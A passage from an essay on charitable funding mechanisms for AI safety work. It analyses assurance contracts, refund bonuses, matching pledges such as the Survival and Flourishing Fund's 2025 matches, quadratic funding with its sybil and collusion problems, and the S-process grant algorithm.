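Donors can also gain by misreporting their preferences when there is an upper limit on how much each charity can use. Peters gives an example with two donors who have $1 each and three charities that can each use only $1. Both donors like the same charity best but disagree about the second. A fair rule would have each donor give 50 cents to the shared favourite and 50 cents to her own second choice. If one donor pretends that her second choice is her first, the rule may send her whole dollar there and leave the other donor to pay for the favourite. As in the giver's dilemma, she leaves the other donor to fund a charity they both value, but she does it by giving a false ranking instead of by waiting.

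When facts change, a fund may also need to take back money that its rule has already assigned. Before X joined, interpretability had $1.5 million, and afterwards it had nothing. A fund that uses the Nash product rule should therefore collect every contribution before it pays anyone. The equilibrium rule for fixed proportions doesn't have this problem, because a new contribution never reduces any project's budget.

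The other problem is that distribution rules, like the mechanisms in the last section, leave no room for donors to learn from one another's reports. Peters considers averaging the donors' estimates of how much good each charity does, then funding the best charities up to the amount they can use. That would draw on what every donor knows, but it could spend a donor's money on a cause she strongly disagrees with.

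## Pledges that depend on what others give

Distribution rules divide money that donors have already committed. But a donor may not want to commit anything until she knows what the others will do, because $1.6 million would be wasted on a $3.0 million suite if nobody else contributed. An assurance contract removes that risk. Each donor pledges a sum, and an organiser collects the pledges only if they cover the cost by a set date. Some crowdfunding sites use the same rule, charging backers only if a project reaches its goal.

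### Splitting the $0.6 million

Any pledges that total exactly $3.0 million form an equilibrium if no donor pledges more than the suite is worth to her ($1.8 million for A, $1.0 million for B and $0.8 million for C). For example, if A pledges $1.6 million, B $0.8 million and C $0.6 million, none of them can cut her pledge by a dollar without losing the suite. Pledges of $1.2 million, $1.0 million and $0.8 million are also an equilibrium, in which A keeps the whole $0.6 million surplus, as are pledges of $1.8 million, $1.0 million and $0.2 million, in which C keeps it.

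Failure is also an equilibrium, because no donor would pay for the whole suite if the other two pledged nothing. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989) that such failures are not equilibria under a stricter definition, which requires each pledge to make sense even if the other donors might make small mistakes. But they assumed that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else.

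A donor who has to guess what others will pledge has good reason to pledge less than the project is worth to her. Suppose A expects B and C to pledge between $1.2 million and $1.8 million together, with every total in that range equally likely. If she pledges the full $1.8 million that the suite is worth to her, it is certain to go ahead, but she gains nothing. If she pledges $1.5 million, it goes ahead half the time and she gains $0.3 million when it does, for an average gain of $0.15 million. No other pledge gives her a higher average gain, so her best choice leaves a worthwhile project with an even chance of failing.

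The organiser can publish a running total and let donors add to their pledges, which helps donors close a small gap. But this also gives each donor a reason to wait until the last day, in case somebody else closes the gap first.

### Paying donors when the threshold is missed

The economist Alex Tabarrok (1998) proposed a remedy in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. An entrepreneur organises the contract and promises a bonus to everyone who signs if too few people do. Suppose she asks A for $1.65 million, B for $0.85 million and C for $0.65 million. If all three sign, she collects $3.15 million and keeps $0.15 million of it as her fee. If anyone declines, the donors who signed pay nothing and she gives each of them $50,000.

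A gains $150,000 by signing if B and C also sign, and $50,000 if either of them declines. If she declines, she gains nothing either way. Signing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is better for her whatever the others do. B and C face the same choice, so all three sign and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus.

Without the bonus, this would be Kuzmics and Steg's rule of fixed prices and vetoes. Under that rule, a donor who expects someone else to veto the project has no reason to sign, but the bonus gives them one. The argument is weaker when there are many donors and only some of them need to sign, because a donor who is confident that enough others will sign can get the project without paying.

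The contract is risky for the entrepreneur if she is unsure how much each donor values the suite. Suppose C turns out to value it at only $0.5 million. Together, the three donors still value it at $3.3 million, more than it costs, but C declines to pay $0.65 million. The suite goes unfunded, and the entrepreneur owes A and B a total of $100,000. If she thinks each donor independently has an 80% chance of signing at her price, she can expect all three to sign about 51% of the time. Her expected bonus bill is $43,200, so she needs a fee of about $84,000 on each success to break even. Raising the prices to cover a larger fee would make refusals more likely.

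The bonus can also attract donors who don't want the project at that price. If C values the suite at $0.5 million and signs, she loses $150,000 if it goes ahead and she has to pay, but gains $50,000 if another donor declines. She should sign if she thinks another donor is more than 75% likely to decline.

A large AI safety funder could take the entrepreneur's place and forgo the fee, risking at most $100,000 on a $3.0 million project. But a donor who shares that funder's values may not care much about the bonus, since she thinks the funder would have put the money to good use anyway.

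Robertas Zubrickas (2014) proposed a version in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* in which donors choose their own pledges and the bonus is proportional to the pledge. Suppose a sponsor adds 10% to every pledge that the organiser returns. While the total is well short of $3.0 million, any donor can earn a bigger bonus by pledging more, so the total rises until it is a dollar short. At that point, a donor with value v who has pledged g gains about v − g by adding the last dollar and 0.1g by holding back, so she adds it if g is below a limit of v/1.1. The limits are $1.64 million for A, $0.91 million for B and $0.73 million for C. Because they add up to $3.27 million, more than the total pledged, at least one donor must be below her limit. She adds the last dollar and the suite goes ahead.

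With a bonus of 20%, the limits add up to exactly $3.0 million, and A pays $1.50 million, B $0.83 million and C $0.67 million. These are the same as the proportional charges from Lindahl pricing, but no donor had to state a value. With a bonus of 30%, the limits add up to $2.77 million, so the donors can stop a dollar short of $3.0 million and collect about $0.9 million from the sponsor. To choose a safe rate, the sponsor must know roughly how far the donors' combined value exceeds the cost, but not each donor's share of that value.

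### Threshold experiments

People fail to contribute because they fear wasting their money or because they hope to benefit while others pay. A refund removes only the fear. *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes et al., 1986) tested the two reasons separately. Each of seven strangers received $5 to keep or give away, and if enough people gave, all seven received $10. In one version, givers got their $5 back if too few people gave. In another, people who had kept their $5 had to hand it over if enough others gave, so they couldn't profit from keeping it. Requiring this payment raised giving far more than offering the refund did.

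Refunds seem to work better when people can choose how much to give. In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Charles Bram Cadsby and Elizabeth Maynes (1999) found that groups reached the threshold more often when members could give any part of their money than when they had to give all or nothing. A refund raised contributions further, especially when the threshold was high. In *Voluntary Contribution Games*, Bagnoli and Michael McKee (1991) tested Bagnoli and Lipman's theory with refunds, and their five-person groups reached the threshold in most rounds.

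Contributions also depend on the step return, which is the project's total value to the group divided by its cost. Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, combined earlier results with a new experiment and found that people contributed more when the step return was higher. The suite's step return is only 1.2, so it would probably be hard to fund.

In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2017) found in experiments that groups funded the project more often when refund bonuses were offered. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021), they and Tabarrok offered the bonus only to people who pledged early. This worked as well as offering it to everyone and cost less, and bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more. But the experimenters assigned each participant a value and knew the surplus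 when they set the bonus, while a sponsor who approaches three foundations has to guess it.

### Matching and displacement

A matching pledge also depends on what others give, but it has no threshold. The pledger adds a fixed amount for each outside dollar, up to a limit, so a fundraiser that falls short of its goal still pays for some of the work.

The logarithmic example shows why a funder might prefer a match to an ordinary grant. A grant of $1.8 million from a fourth funder would only displace A's $1.8 million. If the funder instead matches A's gift dollar for dollar, each dollar she gives adds two to the budget. She gives until the budget reaches $3.6 million, the efficient amount for the three original donors. She still gives $1.8 million herself, so the funder's money adds to her gift instead of displacing it.

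This works only if A believes the funder would withhold the money. If she thinks the project will get the $1.8 million anyway, she has no reason to give.

Even a funder who would withhold matching money if a donor didn't give will usually spend it on something else. As with Good Ventures' implicit match, the offer adds almost nothing for a donor who thinks the funder's next-best grant is nearly as good as the project. If she thinks that grant is worthless, a 1x match doubles the value of her gift. The offer is therefore worth most to donors whose values differ from the funder's, which is an advantage when funding a shared good.

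Field experiments give only moderate support to the idea that matching raises more money from other people. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List wrote to about 50,000 past supporters of an American nonprofit. Offering a match raised the money received per letter by 19%, but offers of $2 or $3 per dollar did no better than $1. For *Matched fundraising* (2011), Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul wrote to opera-goers in Munich on behalf of a charity project. People gave more when the letter announced a large gift from a lead donor than when it used that gift for a match. Neither study involved professional grantmakers, who are more likely to ask what the matcher would otherwise have done.

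### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matches

The largest series of matching pledges in AI safety began in 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the round recommended $34.33 million from one funder, Jaan Tallinn, including $8.83 million in matching pledges to 29 applicants. Another $0.88 million, already awarded as speculation grants (quick grants made before a round ends), also depended on outside gifts.

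Applicants chose their own rates, and the announcement gives 0.5x, 1x and 3x as examples. Of the 29 applicants on the list, 22 chose 1x and none chose 0.5x. To claim the full $8.83 million, the 29 would have had to raise about $15.4 million from others, including $9.1 million by the four with rates of 0.25x.

| Organisation | Pledge | Rate | Outside gifts needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
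| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,392,000 | 1x | $1,392,000 | 31 December 2025 |
| Palisade Research | $928,000 | 1x | $928,000 | 31 March 2026 |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | 0.25x | $2,876,000 | 30 September 2026 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $500,000 | 0.25x | $2,000,000 | 31 March 2026 |
| METR | $428,000 | 1x | $428,000 | 30 September 2026 |
| AI Safety Camp | $110,000 | 1x | $110,000 | 31 March 2026 |

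Applicants had a strong reason to accept a match. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains how the algorithm that turns recommenders' judgements into grants favours applicants who do. The algorithm first works out what each applicant would get without matching, and the value of that money according to the recommenders' marginal value functions. It then recalculates the value with the outside money the applicant would need to claim the match included, allowing for the chance that some of the match goes unclaimed. Dividing the second value by the first gives the applicant's "leverage multiplier". The algorithm multiplies the marginal value functions by this number and calculates the grants again.

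Suppose an applicant who would otherwise get a $100,000 grant takes all of it as a match, and is sure to raise enough from other donors to claim it in full. Suppose also that every dollar does the same amount of good. A 1x match then brings the applicant's total to $200,000, a multiplier of 2. A 0.25x match brings it to $500,000, a multiplier of 5, and a 4x match brings it to $125,000, a multiplier of 1.25. In practice the multipliers will be lower, because later dollars usually do less good than earlier ones.

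The multiplier counts outside gifts as results of the match, though they might have arrived anyway. The fund's rules exclude money from Tallinn and money that an applicant receives before the fund announces the match. But a gift counts even if the donor promised it earlier or has never heard of the match. An applicant that expects a large grant from another foundation can therefore request a low rate, get a bigger boost from the algorithm and use that grant to claim the match. It can list donors whose gifts should not count, but it doesn't have to.

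FAR AI, a safety research organisation, was in a position to do this, though that doesn't mean it planned to. Its $719,000 pledge required $2.9 million from others, and it secured over $30 million of commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Gifts from those two funders would have been eligible if the money arrived within the matching period and FAR AI had not excluded them.

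The rule makes more sense given another of the programme's goals, which is to defer partly to other donors on how much a grantee should receive. A gift promised before the match is good evidence that someone else values the work. But the multiplier also treats the gift as good evidence that the match drew in new money, when it is poor evidence of that.

### How much the matches brought in

The last 2025 pledges expired on 30 September 2026. The fund's announcement lists what Tallinn pledged but not how much of it organisations later claimed, and the organisations' own figures are incomplete.

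The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, is the clearest success. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and received the full match of about $1.6 million, which seems to include its $215,000 speculation grant. Donors gave $0.51 million before 25 December and $1.29 million from that day on, including $0.58 million on 31 December. MIRI says that many of them rallied to secure the match. The timing fits that explanation, but many American donors also give in the last week of the year for tax reasons. The last $0.2 million was unmatched because the total had passed $1.6 million.

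In January another donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its $6 million goal. If that donor would have filled whatever gap was left, the small donors' gifts and the money Tallinn added to them reduced the new donor's gift by the same amount. A match can therefore be real when a donor accepts it but add nothing to the final budget. Small donors could not have known in December that the later offer would have this effect.

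Only partial figures are available for other organisations. AI Safety Camp, which trains new researchers, had up to $50,000 of its $110,000 match left before its March deadline, so it had probably secured more than half. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1.46 million raised on one donation platform, against the $2.0 million Lightcone needed for its full pledge. Palisade Research's *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* showed only $52,667 raised on the same platform, with a match of up to $1.1 million available. Lightcone and Palisade may both have received much more by other routes.

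METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do, is the closest of these to the suite in our example. Its $428,000 match made up most of the $548,000 recommended for it in the round. METR's *Why donate?* doesn't indicate how much of the match METR claimed. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This protects its independence but rules out many of the people who have recently become rich enough to make large gifts.

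Some matches may have raised money that the recipient hardly needed. ALTER (2025), an Israeli research group, had enough for its basic work through most of 2026 but asked for more donations to collect its $22,000 match. Such a match may tempt donors to keep giving to an organisation when they no longer think another dollar would be well spent.

The fund also pays out at least $10,000 at a time, so its smallest matches work as partial assurance contracts. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for exercises about AI competition, had a 1x match worth up to $26,000 but needed $10,000 in gifts to receive any of it. If gifts fell short, donors would not get their money back, as they would under a full assurance contract, so the first donors risked giving without a match. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the programme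 continued in 2026.

### Which safety goods suit a threshold

An assurance contract suits a new evaluation team well. The team needs a minimum number of engineers, a computing budget and perhaps a year of salaries before anyone will leave another job to join. Half of that money might produce nothing, so donors can believe an organiser who says the project won't start without the rest. They can also check whether it has started.

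The organiser still has to choose the threshold, and donors can't easily tell whether she has set it higher than necessary. If pledges reach $2.9 million for a team that costs $3.0 million, donors will suspect that the team could manage with one fewer engineer, or that a large funder will cover the difference. Those who expect a large funder to cover the gap will pledge less next time.

Conditional pledges are a poor fit for maintaining an existing tool, because each extra dollar buys a little more bug fixing and adaptation to new models. In the logarithmic example, a maintenance team could announce it will accept nothing unless it raises the efficient $3.6 million. But nobody would believe it would turn away A's $1.8 million, so B and C would wait for A to pay. The team would also have to repeat the threat every year, while people kept using the old version of the tool.

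A match avoids the all-or-nothing threat, but an annual match gives donors a reason to hold back gifts until the next offer. For a new project, the organiser can include several years of upkeep in the first threshold, as the suite's $3.0 million threshold does. Donors then agree to pay for maintenance when refusing could still mean losing the whole project.

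## Quadratic funding

With an ordinary match, the funder picks one rate for everybody without knowing how much each donor values the project. Quadratic funding calculates the rate from the gifts themselves. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed it for a sponsor who has money but doesn't know which projects deserve it. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If n donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project's budget is

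F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If two donors give $1 million each, the project gets $4 million, including $2 million from a matching pool. A project with only one donor gets no match, because squaring the square root of a single gift gives back the original amount.

### Why the budget is efficient

Let S be the sum of the square roots, so that F = S². When donor i gives another dollar, the budget grows by S/√cᵢ dollars. She keeps giving until her last dollar is worth exactly a dollar to her. If Vᵢ′(F) is what one more dollar in the budget is worth to her, she stops when

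Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1, or Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S.

Across all the donors, the right-hand sides of this equation add up to S/S, which is 1. The next dollar in the budget is therefore worth exactly $1 to the donors together, which is Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount.

In the logarithmic example with donors A, B and C, the rule produces the efficient budget of $3.6 million. A gives $0.90 million, B $0.28 million and C $0.18 million, and the pool adds $2.24 million. A's last dollar adds $2.00 to the budget, B's adds $3.60 and C's adds $4.50. An extra dollar of budget therefore costs each donor her Lindahl price, although no donor has stated how much she values the good.

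All three donors also do better by giving than by staying out. If A gave nothing, B and C would still give, but the budget would be only $1.8 million. Her participation doubles that, which is worth $1.25 million to her and costs her $0.90 million. B and C gain only about $48,000 and $23,000 from taking part.

The rule isn't truthful, because each donor's best gift depends on what the others give. Suppose A announces first that she will give only $0.42 million. B and C respond by raising their gifts to $0.34 million and $0.22 million. A ends up $93,000 better off than in the efficient outcome, but the budget falls to $2.9 million.

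### Where the money comes from

The proof requires someone outside the group to cover the $2.24 million, and it assumes that the donors don't care what else that money could have bought. It also assumes that each donor is one identifiable person or organisation, decides alone, counts only her own benefit, and values each extra dollar in the budget less than the one before.

The last assumption fails for the all-or-nothing suite. Suppose the suite still costs $3.0 million but is worth only $0.4 million to each donor, or $1.2 million in total. If each gives $0.33 million, the formula produces the full $3.0 million. No donor will withdraw, because she would lose the suite, so the pool spends $2.0 million on a project that the donors should not have bought. Buterin and colleagues suggest adding an assurance contract for projects like this, which would protect the donors from wasting their gifts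 but would not protect the pool.

Even for suitable projects, the pool has to be large. If gifts stay the same size, twice as many donors bring in four times the budget. Buterin and colleagues therefore describe a capped version, in which the budget is

F = α(√c₁ + … + √cₙ)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + … + cₙ).

A funder with little money picks a small α, but donors then stop giving too early. With many small donors and an α of 0.1, they stop when another dollar in the budget would still be worth about $10 to them combined.

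Organisers can also fix the pool in advance and divide it in proportion to the formula's results, a version that Pasquini (2022) studies in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*. A bigger match for one project then means a smaller match for the others, which gives donors another reason to misreport. A reader of Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* (2024) worked out an example with three donors who have $1 each. The first likes two projects equally, the second likes only one of those, and the third likes only a project that the first considers useless. If the first donor splits her dollar honestly, 77% of the pool goes to projects she likes. If she gives the whole dollar to the project that the second donor also supports, 80% does.

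### False identities

A donor who gives $1 million under her own name gets no match. If she splits the same $1 million across four accounts, each gift of $250,000 has a square root of 500. The four roots add up to 2,000, and squaring that gives the project $4 million, $3 million of it from the matching pool. With ten accounts, the project would get $10 million. If the project is a sham that returns the money to her, she can repeat this until the pool is empty.

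A cap doesn't solve the problem. Buterin and colleagues consider a fraudster who poses as 20 donors, each giving $1,000, when α is 0.1. They calculate that her project receives $40,000 and conclude that fraud is profitable only with more than 1/α identities, which here means more than ten. But they leave out the second term of their formula, which also passes on 90% of her gifts. With that term, the project receives $58,000, and two identities are enough to make a profit. *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, confirms that two cooperating donors can extract any amount this way, whatever the matching coefficient.

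*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) measured a similar weakness in quadratic voting, where a voter's influence grows with the square root of the tokens she holds. It replayed past votes at five online organisations. At Uniswap, an attacker with $74,900 spread over many accounts could have matched all the honest votes. Under ordinary token voting, she would have needed about 4,000 times as much. The calculation assumes that honest voters don't react, and it concerns votes rather than grants, but in both cases the square root creates an incentive to split money across accounts.

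Identity checks are the obvious defence. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, has used quadratic funding since 2018. In October 2025 it matched a gift only if the gift was worth more than $1 and the donor's account passed a check by Passport, a service that scores how likely an account is to belong to a real, unique person. According to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, passing required a score above 50 or more than 15 verified credentials. A stricter threshold stops more fraud but also excludes more honest donors, who then have less reason to give because their gifts aren't matched.

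### Real donors who cooperate

Donors with genuine identities can exploit the rule too. Suppose two foundations each have $1 million and a favourite project that the other doesn't care about. If each funds only its own favourite, each project gets $1 million. If they agree to split their money equally between the two projects, each project gets $2 million. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) finds the equivalent result for quadratic voting, where two colluding voters each multiply their influence by √2.

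Buterin and colleagues thought that large conspiracies would tend to collapse. In their example, 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project with an α of 0.1, and each gets about $10,000 back. A member who secretly gives nothing still receives $9,801 and keeps her $1,000, so cheating leaves her $801 better off. This is less reassuring when the donors are a few foundations that can detect cheating by reading each other's grant announcements. Buterin and colleagues admit to a paradox, since the rule is meant to build communities but works only if members have no strong ties outside it.

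One remedy limits what each pair of donors can draw from the pool. The match is a sum over pairs, in which the pair i and j adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ). In the logarithmic example, A and B account for $1.0 million of the match, A and C for $0.8 million, and B and C for $0.44 million. Pairwise limits reduce a pair's match more when the two donors give more to the same projects. But if the organiser capped each pair's match at $0.1 million, A, B and C would get at most $0.3 million between them, even though they are honest and want the same thing. A thousand small donors make up almost 500,000 pairs, so the same limit might not affect them. False accounts create new pairs, so the limits also need identity checks to work.

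Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe a second remedy, which Gitcoin calls cluster matching. It calculates the match from pairs of groups instead of pairs of people. Gifts within a group are added together, so twenty false accounts in the same group attract no more match than one account that gives the same total. A project gets a large match only if members of different groups support it. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated the supporters of each project as a group, which penalises honest agreement. One organiser told Miller and colleagues that people who had independently reached the same conclusion after watching the same projects deliver now counted for less.

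### What happened at Gitcoin

Most of the money in Gitcoin's rounds comes from the matching pool. Gitcoin reports that its spring 2024 round raised $680,935 from donors and had a pool of $1.6 million. Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap* (2024) reports that some 28,000 donors gave about $294,000 that autumn, or $10.50 each, in addition to a pool of $1.5 million. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* covers two rounds for open-source software in October 2025, which had a pool of $300,000 and raised $36,657 from 1,286 donors. For each dollar they gave, donors therefore directed about $5 of pool money in autumn 2024 and $8 a year later. The rounds differed in scope, which partly explains the fall in the number of donors.

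It is much harder to establish how many of these donors were real. Gitcoin claimed that spring 2024 had "fewer sybils" (false accounts) and 20% fewer donors overall. But a platform can count only the false accounts it catches, so a drop in that count might mean either that fraud had fallen or that fraudsters had become better at avoiding detection.

Miller and colleagues' evidence isn't fully independent, because they designed cluster matching and Weyl also helped invent the original rule. But they interviewed eight organisers who didn't work for Gitcoin and whom they hadn't consulted before. Six of the eight complained that the original rule rewarded popularity too much. All eight preferred cluster matching as a way to divide money, but four worried that it gave people less reason to take part. Of the 38 rounds that Gitcoin had hosted since late 2023, 32 used cluster matching or a blend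 of the two methods, and these gave out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total.

Cluster matching spread the matching pool more widely in a 2024 environmental round on Giveth, another donation platform. It raised the match for 58 of 75 projects and lowered it for 15, according to Giveth's *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024). These figures don't measure whether the money was better spent.

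*Composting Gitcoin 2.0*, a post on Gitcoin's governance forum, concludes that by 2024–2025 the market no longer wanted only quadratic funding software. MathildaDV's *Gitcoin DAO* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Gitcoin was preparing to close its grants programme and start a new funding initiative.

### Would it work for a few large foundations?

A sponsor who fills a quadratic pool lets other people decide where the money goes. This suits a sponsor with no opinion about the projects, but the large AI safety funders employ staff to form opinions. If Coefficient Giving filled a pool for A, B and C, its money would serve their values, including B's concern about discrimination, in proportion to what they were willing to pay. Coefficient Giving would have to prefer that to the grants its own staff recommend. Gitcoin and outside partners shared the cost of the whole October 2025 programme,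 with Gitcoin contributing $1.175 million and the partners about $632,500.

The donors may also care about the sponsor's other grants. Suppose A, B and C each value a dollar of those grants at a third of a dollar. Each then counts the money her gift draws from the pool as a partial loss, and the budget reaches only about $2.2 million instead of $3.6 million. The budget is the same if there is no sponsor and the three donors agree to fill the pool in equal shares. In that case, B and C would be worse off than if they let A alone pay for $1.8 million of evaluations, so they would have no reason to agree.

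Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding overfunds a project if donors already count one another's benefit, because the formula then counts that benefit twice. If A, B and C each give the other two donors' benefit half the weight of their own, the budget rises to $7.2 million, twice the efficient amount, and the pool pays about $4.8 million of it. If the pool is fixed, the extra money comes at the expense of other projects. Miller and colleagues give an extreme example in which a project that benefits one person takes the whole pool because so many others donate on that person's behalf.

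AI safety donors probably care both about one another's aims and about what a sponsor would otherwise fund. These two concerns cause errors in opposite directions, but the errors won't necessarily cancel out.

Token gifts are also valuable when there are few donors. If A gives $1.8 million and B and C give $10,000 each, the matching pool adds about $560,000. A therefore has a strong incentive to ask two friendly foundations for $10,000 each and return the favour later. An identity check would confirm that all three are separate legal entities, but not whether their boards decided independently.

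Unlike distribution rules, quadratic funding can let donors object to a project. Buterin and colleagues show that donors can pay to reduce a project's budget if the square roots of their payments are subtracted instead of added, and that the result is still efficient if the other assumptions hold. In the logarithmic example, a fourth donor who thought the evaluations did harm could spend $100,000 to cut the budget from $3.6 million to $2.5 million, if A, B and C left their gifts unchanged. Most funders would dislike explaining such a payment to the grantee. Manifund leaned against allowing negative gifts in its own round because they could cause drama.

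### A community round that included AI safety

In August 2024, Manifund ran a quadratic funding round that included some AI safety projects. The round was for the wider effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. An anonymous donor supplied all $200,000. Manifund gave half to participants, in amounts of $100 to $800 each, to direct to projects they liked, and used the other half as the matching pool. It relied mostly on participants' own reports of who they were. The organiser wasn't very worried about fraud because the sums were small and nobody could withdraw the money for themselves.

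Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 54 payouts from the pool, totaling $99,230. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, got $24,628. Act I, a project on how groups of AI models and people behave together, got $14,830. MATS, which trains safety researchers, got $1,501, and WhiteBox Research got $575 for an interpretability fellowship. Four projects, two of them animal welfare groups, received 64% of the money, and half of the projects got less than $500.

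These results are weak evidence of what the projects were worth to donors. The efficiency proof assumes that each donor weighs a gift against other uses of her own money, but most participants were giving away money they could spend only in the round, though they could add their own. Manifund also suggested that participants reward projects for value they had already received, which favours a forum most of them read over a fellowship few had attended. Manifund offered to run a similar round for technical AI safety if somebody paid for it.

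### Doing without the pool

The hardest condition to meet is the outside sponsor, and one variant of the rule tries to remove it. Each donor signs a contract that raises her payment as the others pay more, up to a limit she chooses. The contract looks for a number h that satisfies two equations at once:

h = √p₁ + √p₂ + … + √pₙ

pᵢ = Lᵢ × (2/π) × arctan(kᵢh).

Here pᵢ is donor i's payment, Lᵢ is her limit, and kᵢ determines how quickly her payment approaches the limit. The arctangent rises steeply at first and then levels off, so her payment never exceeds her limit.

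Suppose three donors each set a limit of $1 million, and k is 1 for all of them, with money measured in millions. The first donor to sign pays $0.33 million. When the second signs, both pay $0.65 million. When the third signs, all three pay $0.77 million, for a total of $2.31 million. The third donor pays $0.77 million but adds about $1.01 million to the project, because the other two also pay more when she signs.

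The donors now pay for everything, so the efficiency proof no longer applies. False accounts also remain a problem. Under the variant's proposal, if nobody can keep false accounts out, the contract could use the plain sum of payments instead of the square roots, which would give small donors less leverage.

The author's other doubts are about strategy. A donor may decide that others will fund the project without her. If many people would have signed anyway, her signature adds less than the contract seemed to promise, and she can't calculate how much it adds without predicting what everyone else will do.

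Nobody has settled how to choose k either. Donors who could choose their own would pick the lowest available to keep their payments down. If everyone has the same k, the early signers may all come close to their limits, and a newcomer's signature would then barely raise their payments. Giving each new signer a lower k than the last would preserve new signers' leverage, but each donor would then pay less by signing later, so they might all wait for someone else to go first.

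## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

Unlike quadratic funding, the S-process suits a funder who wants expert advice but doesn't want to rely on one expert. Several recommenders study the applications, the funder decides how far to trust each of them, and software turns their judgements into grants. The S stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the process, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* links to a presentation that describes it as "multi-funder delegation of public goods funding". The fund distributed $2.0 million in its late 2019 round, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and expected to distribute $34.9 million from its 2025 round.

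### How a round works

Zvi Mowshowitz has been a recommender four times and wrote a detailed account of his first round, in 2021. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the core process has stayed the same since then, apart from a new preliminary review of applications.

In 2021, Tallinn chose six recommenders from a list of candidates, partly at random, and tried to include a range of views. The recommenders skimmed the applications, declared their conflicts of interest and voted on how to handle them. Each recommender then gave every project a marginal value function, defined by three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the total the project could usefully spend, and the shape of the curve between those two points. The curve was a straight line by default, but a recommender could bend it outwards so that the value stayed high for most of the budget and then dropped.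 An imaginary applicant called "hold" represented saving the money for a later round.

The recommenders met three or four times to argue about the applications, and the software showed them where they disagreed. They could change their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funders drew similar curves for the recommenders. A funder might send money through the recommender he trusted most until her next grant seemed no better than another recommender's first, and then split the rest between the two. In 2021, the recommender with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least.

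The software then lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, it moves $1,000 from one recommender's share to the project where her curves show the highest value for the next dollar, given everything the project has already received from anyone. This continues until the money runs out. The funder can adjust the result and doesn't have to follow it.

Curves that only slope downwards can't describe the $3.0 million suite from the first section, because the suite is worth nothing until it is fully funded. A recommender would have to pretend that the early dollars are useful. The turns might then leave the suite with $1.2 million, and somebody would have to correct the result by hand. The process works better for a team that can put a smaller grant to use by hiring one more engineer.

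### Two recommenders and three projects

Suppose a funder has $1.4 million and trusts recommenders R and S equally, so each directs $0.7 million. An interpretability project, an evaluation project and a legal project apply. Each can use up to $1.0 million, and the value of an additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at that amount. Both recommenders value the first dollar to evaluations at 5. R values the first dollar to interpretability at 10 and legal work at nothing, while S values the first dollar to legal work at 10 and interpretability at nothing.

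R gives her first $0.5 million to interpretability. After that, another dollar to interpretability is worth 5 to her, the same as the first dollar to evaluations, so she starts to fund both. S does the same with legal work and evaluations. When the money runs out, interpretability and legal work have $0.6 million each, and evaluations, the only project both recommenders want, has $0.2 million.

| Division of $1.4 million | Interpretability | Evaluations | Legal work | Value to R | Value to S |
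|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and S report honestly | $0.60m | $0.20m | $0.60m | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Equal split | $0.47m | $0.47m | $0.47m | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| R hides her interest in evaluations | $0.70m | $0.13m | $0.57m | 5.2 | 4.7 |

By their own curves, both recommenders would prefer an equal split. R would lose some interpretability work but gain more from the larger evaluation budget. The software doesn't produce this split because it spends R's money only on what R wants most, without counting the benefit to S of a dollar spent on evaluations. The result is again the private-provision equilibrium, with the shared good underfunded. The S-process does spare the recommenders the guesswork of separate giving, since the software allocates each $1,000 based on the money already given and nobody has to wait to see what the others do.

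The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally prefers projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" to projects that every recommender is excited about. One recommender may know something the others don't, and requiring everyone's approval would rule out unusual projects. There was also a practical reason in 2021. The recommenders together found uses for nearly all of the $9.6 million, but Mowshowitz thought that any one of them, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it because no one person saw enough good projects.

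### The synthetic mean recommender

In 2024 the fund added a simulated participant that follows the average of all the recommenders' curves, weighted equally. It favors projects that many recommenders value moderately. In the example, the average value of the first dollar is 5 for all three projects, and if the simulated participant directed the whole $1.4 million, they would get the equal split that R and S both prefer.

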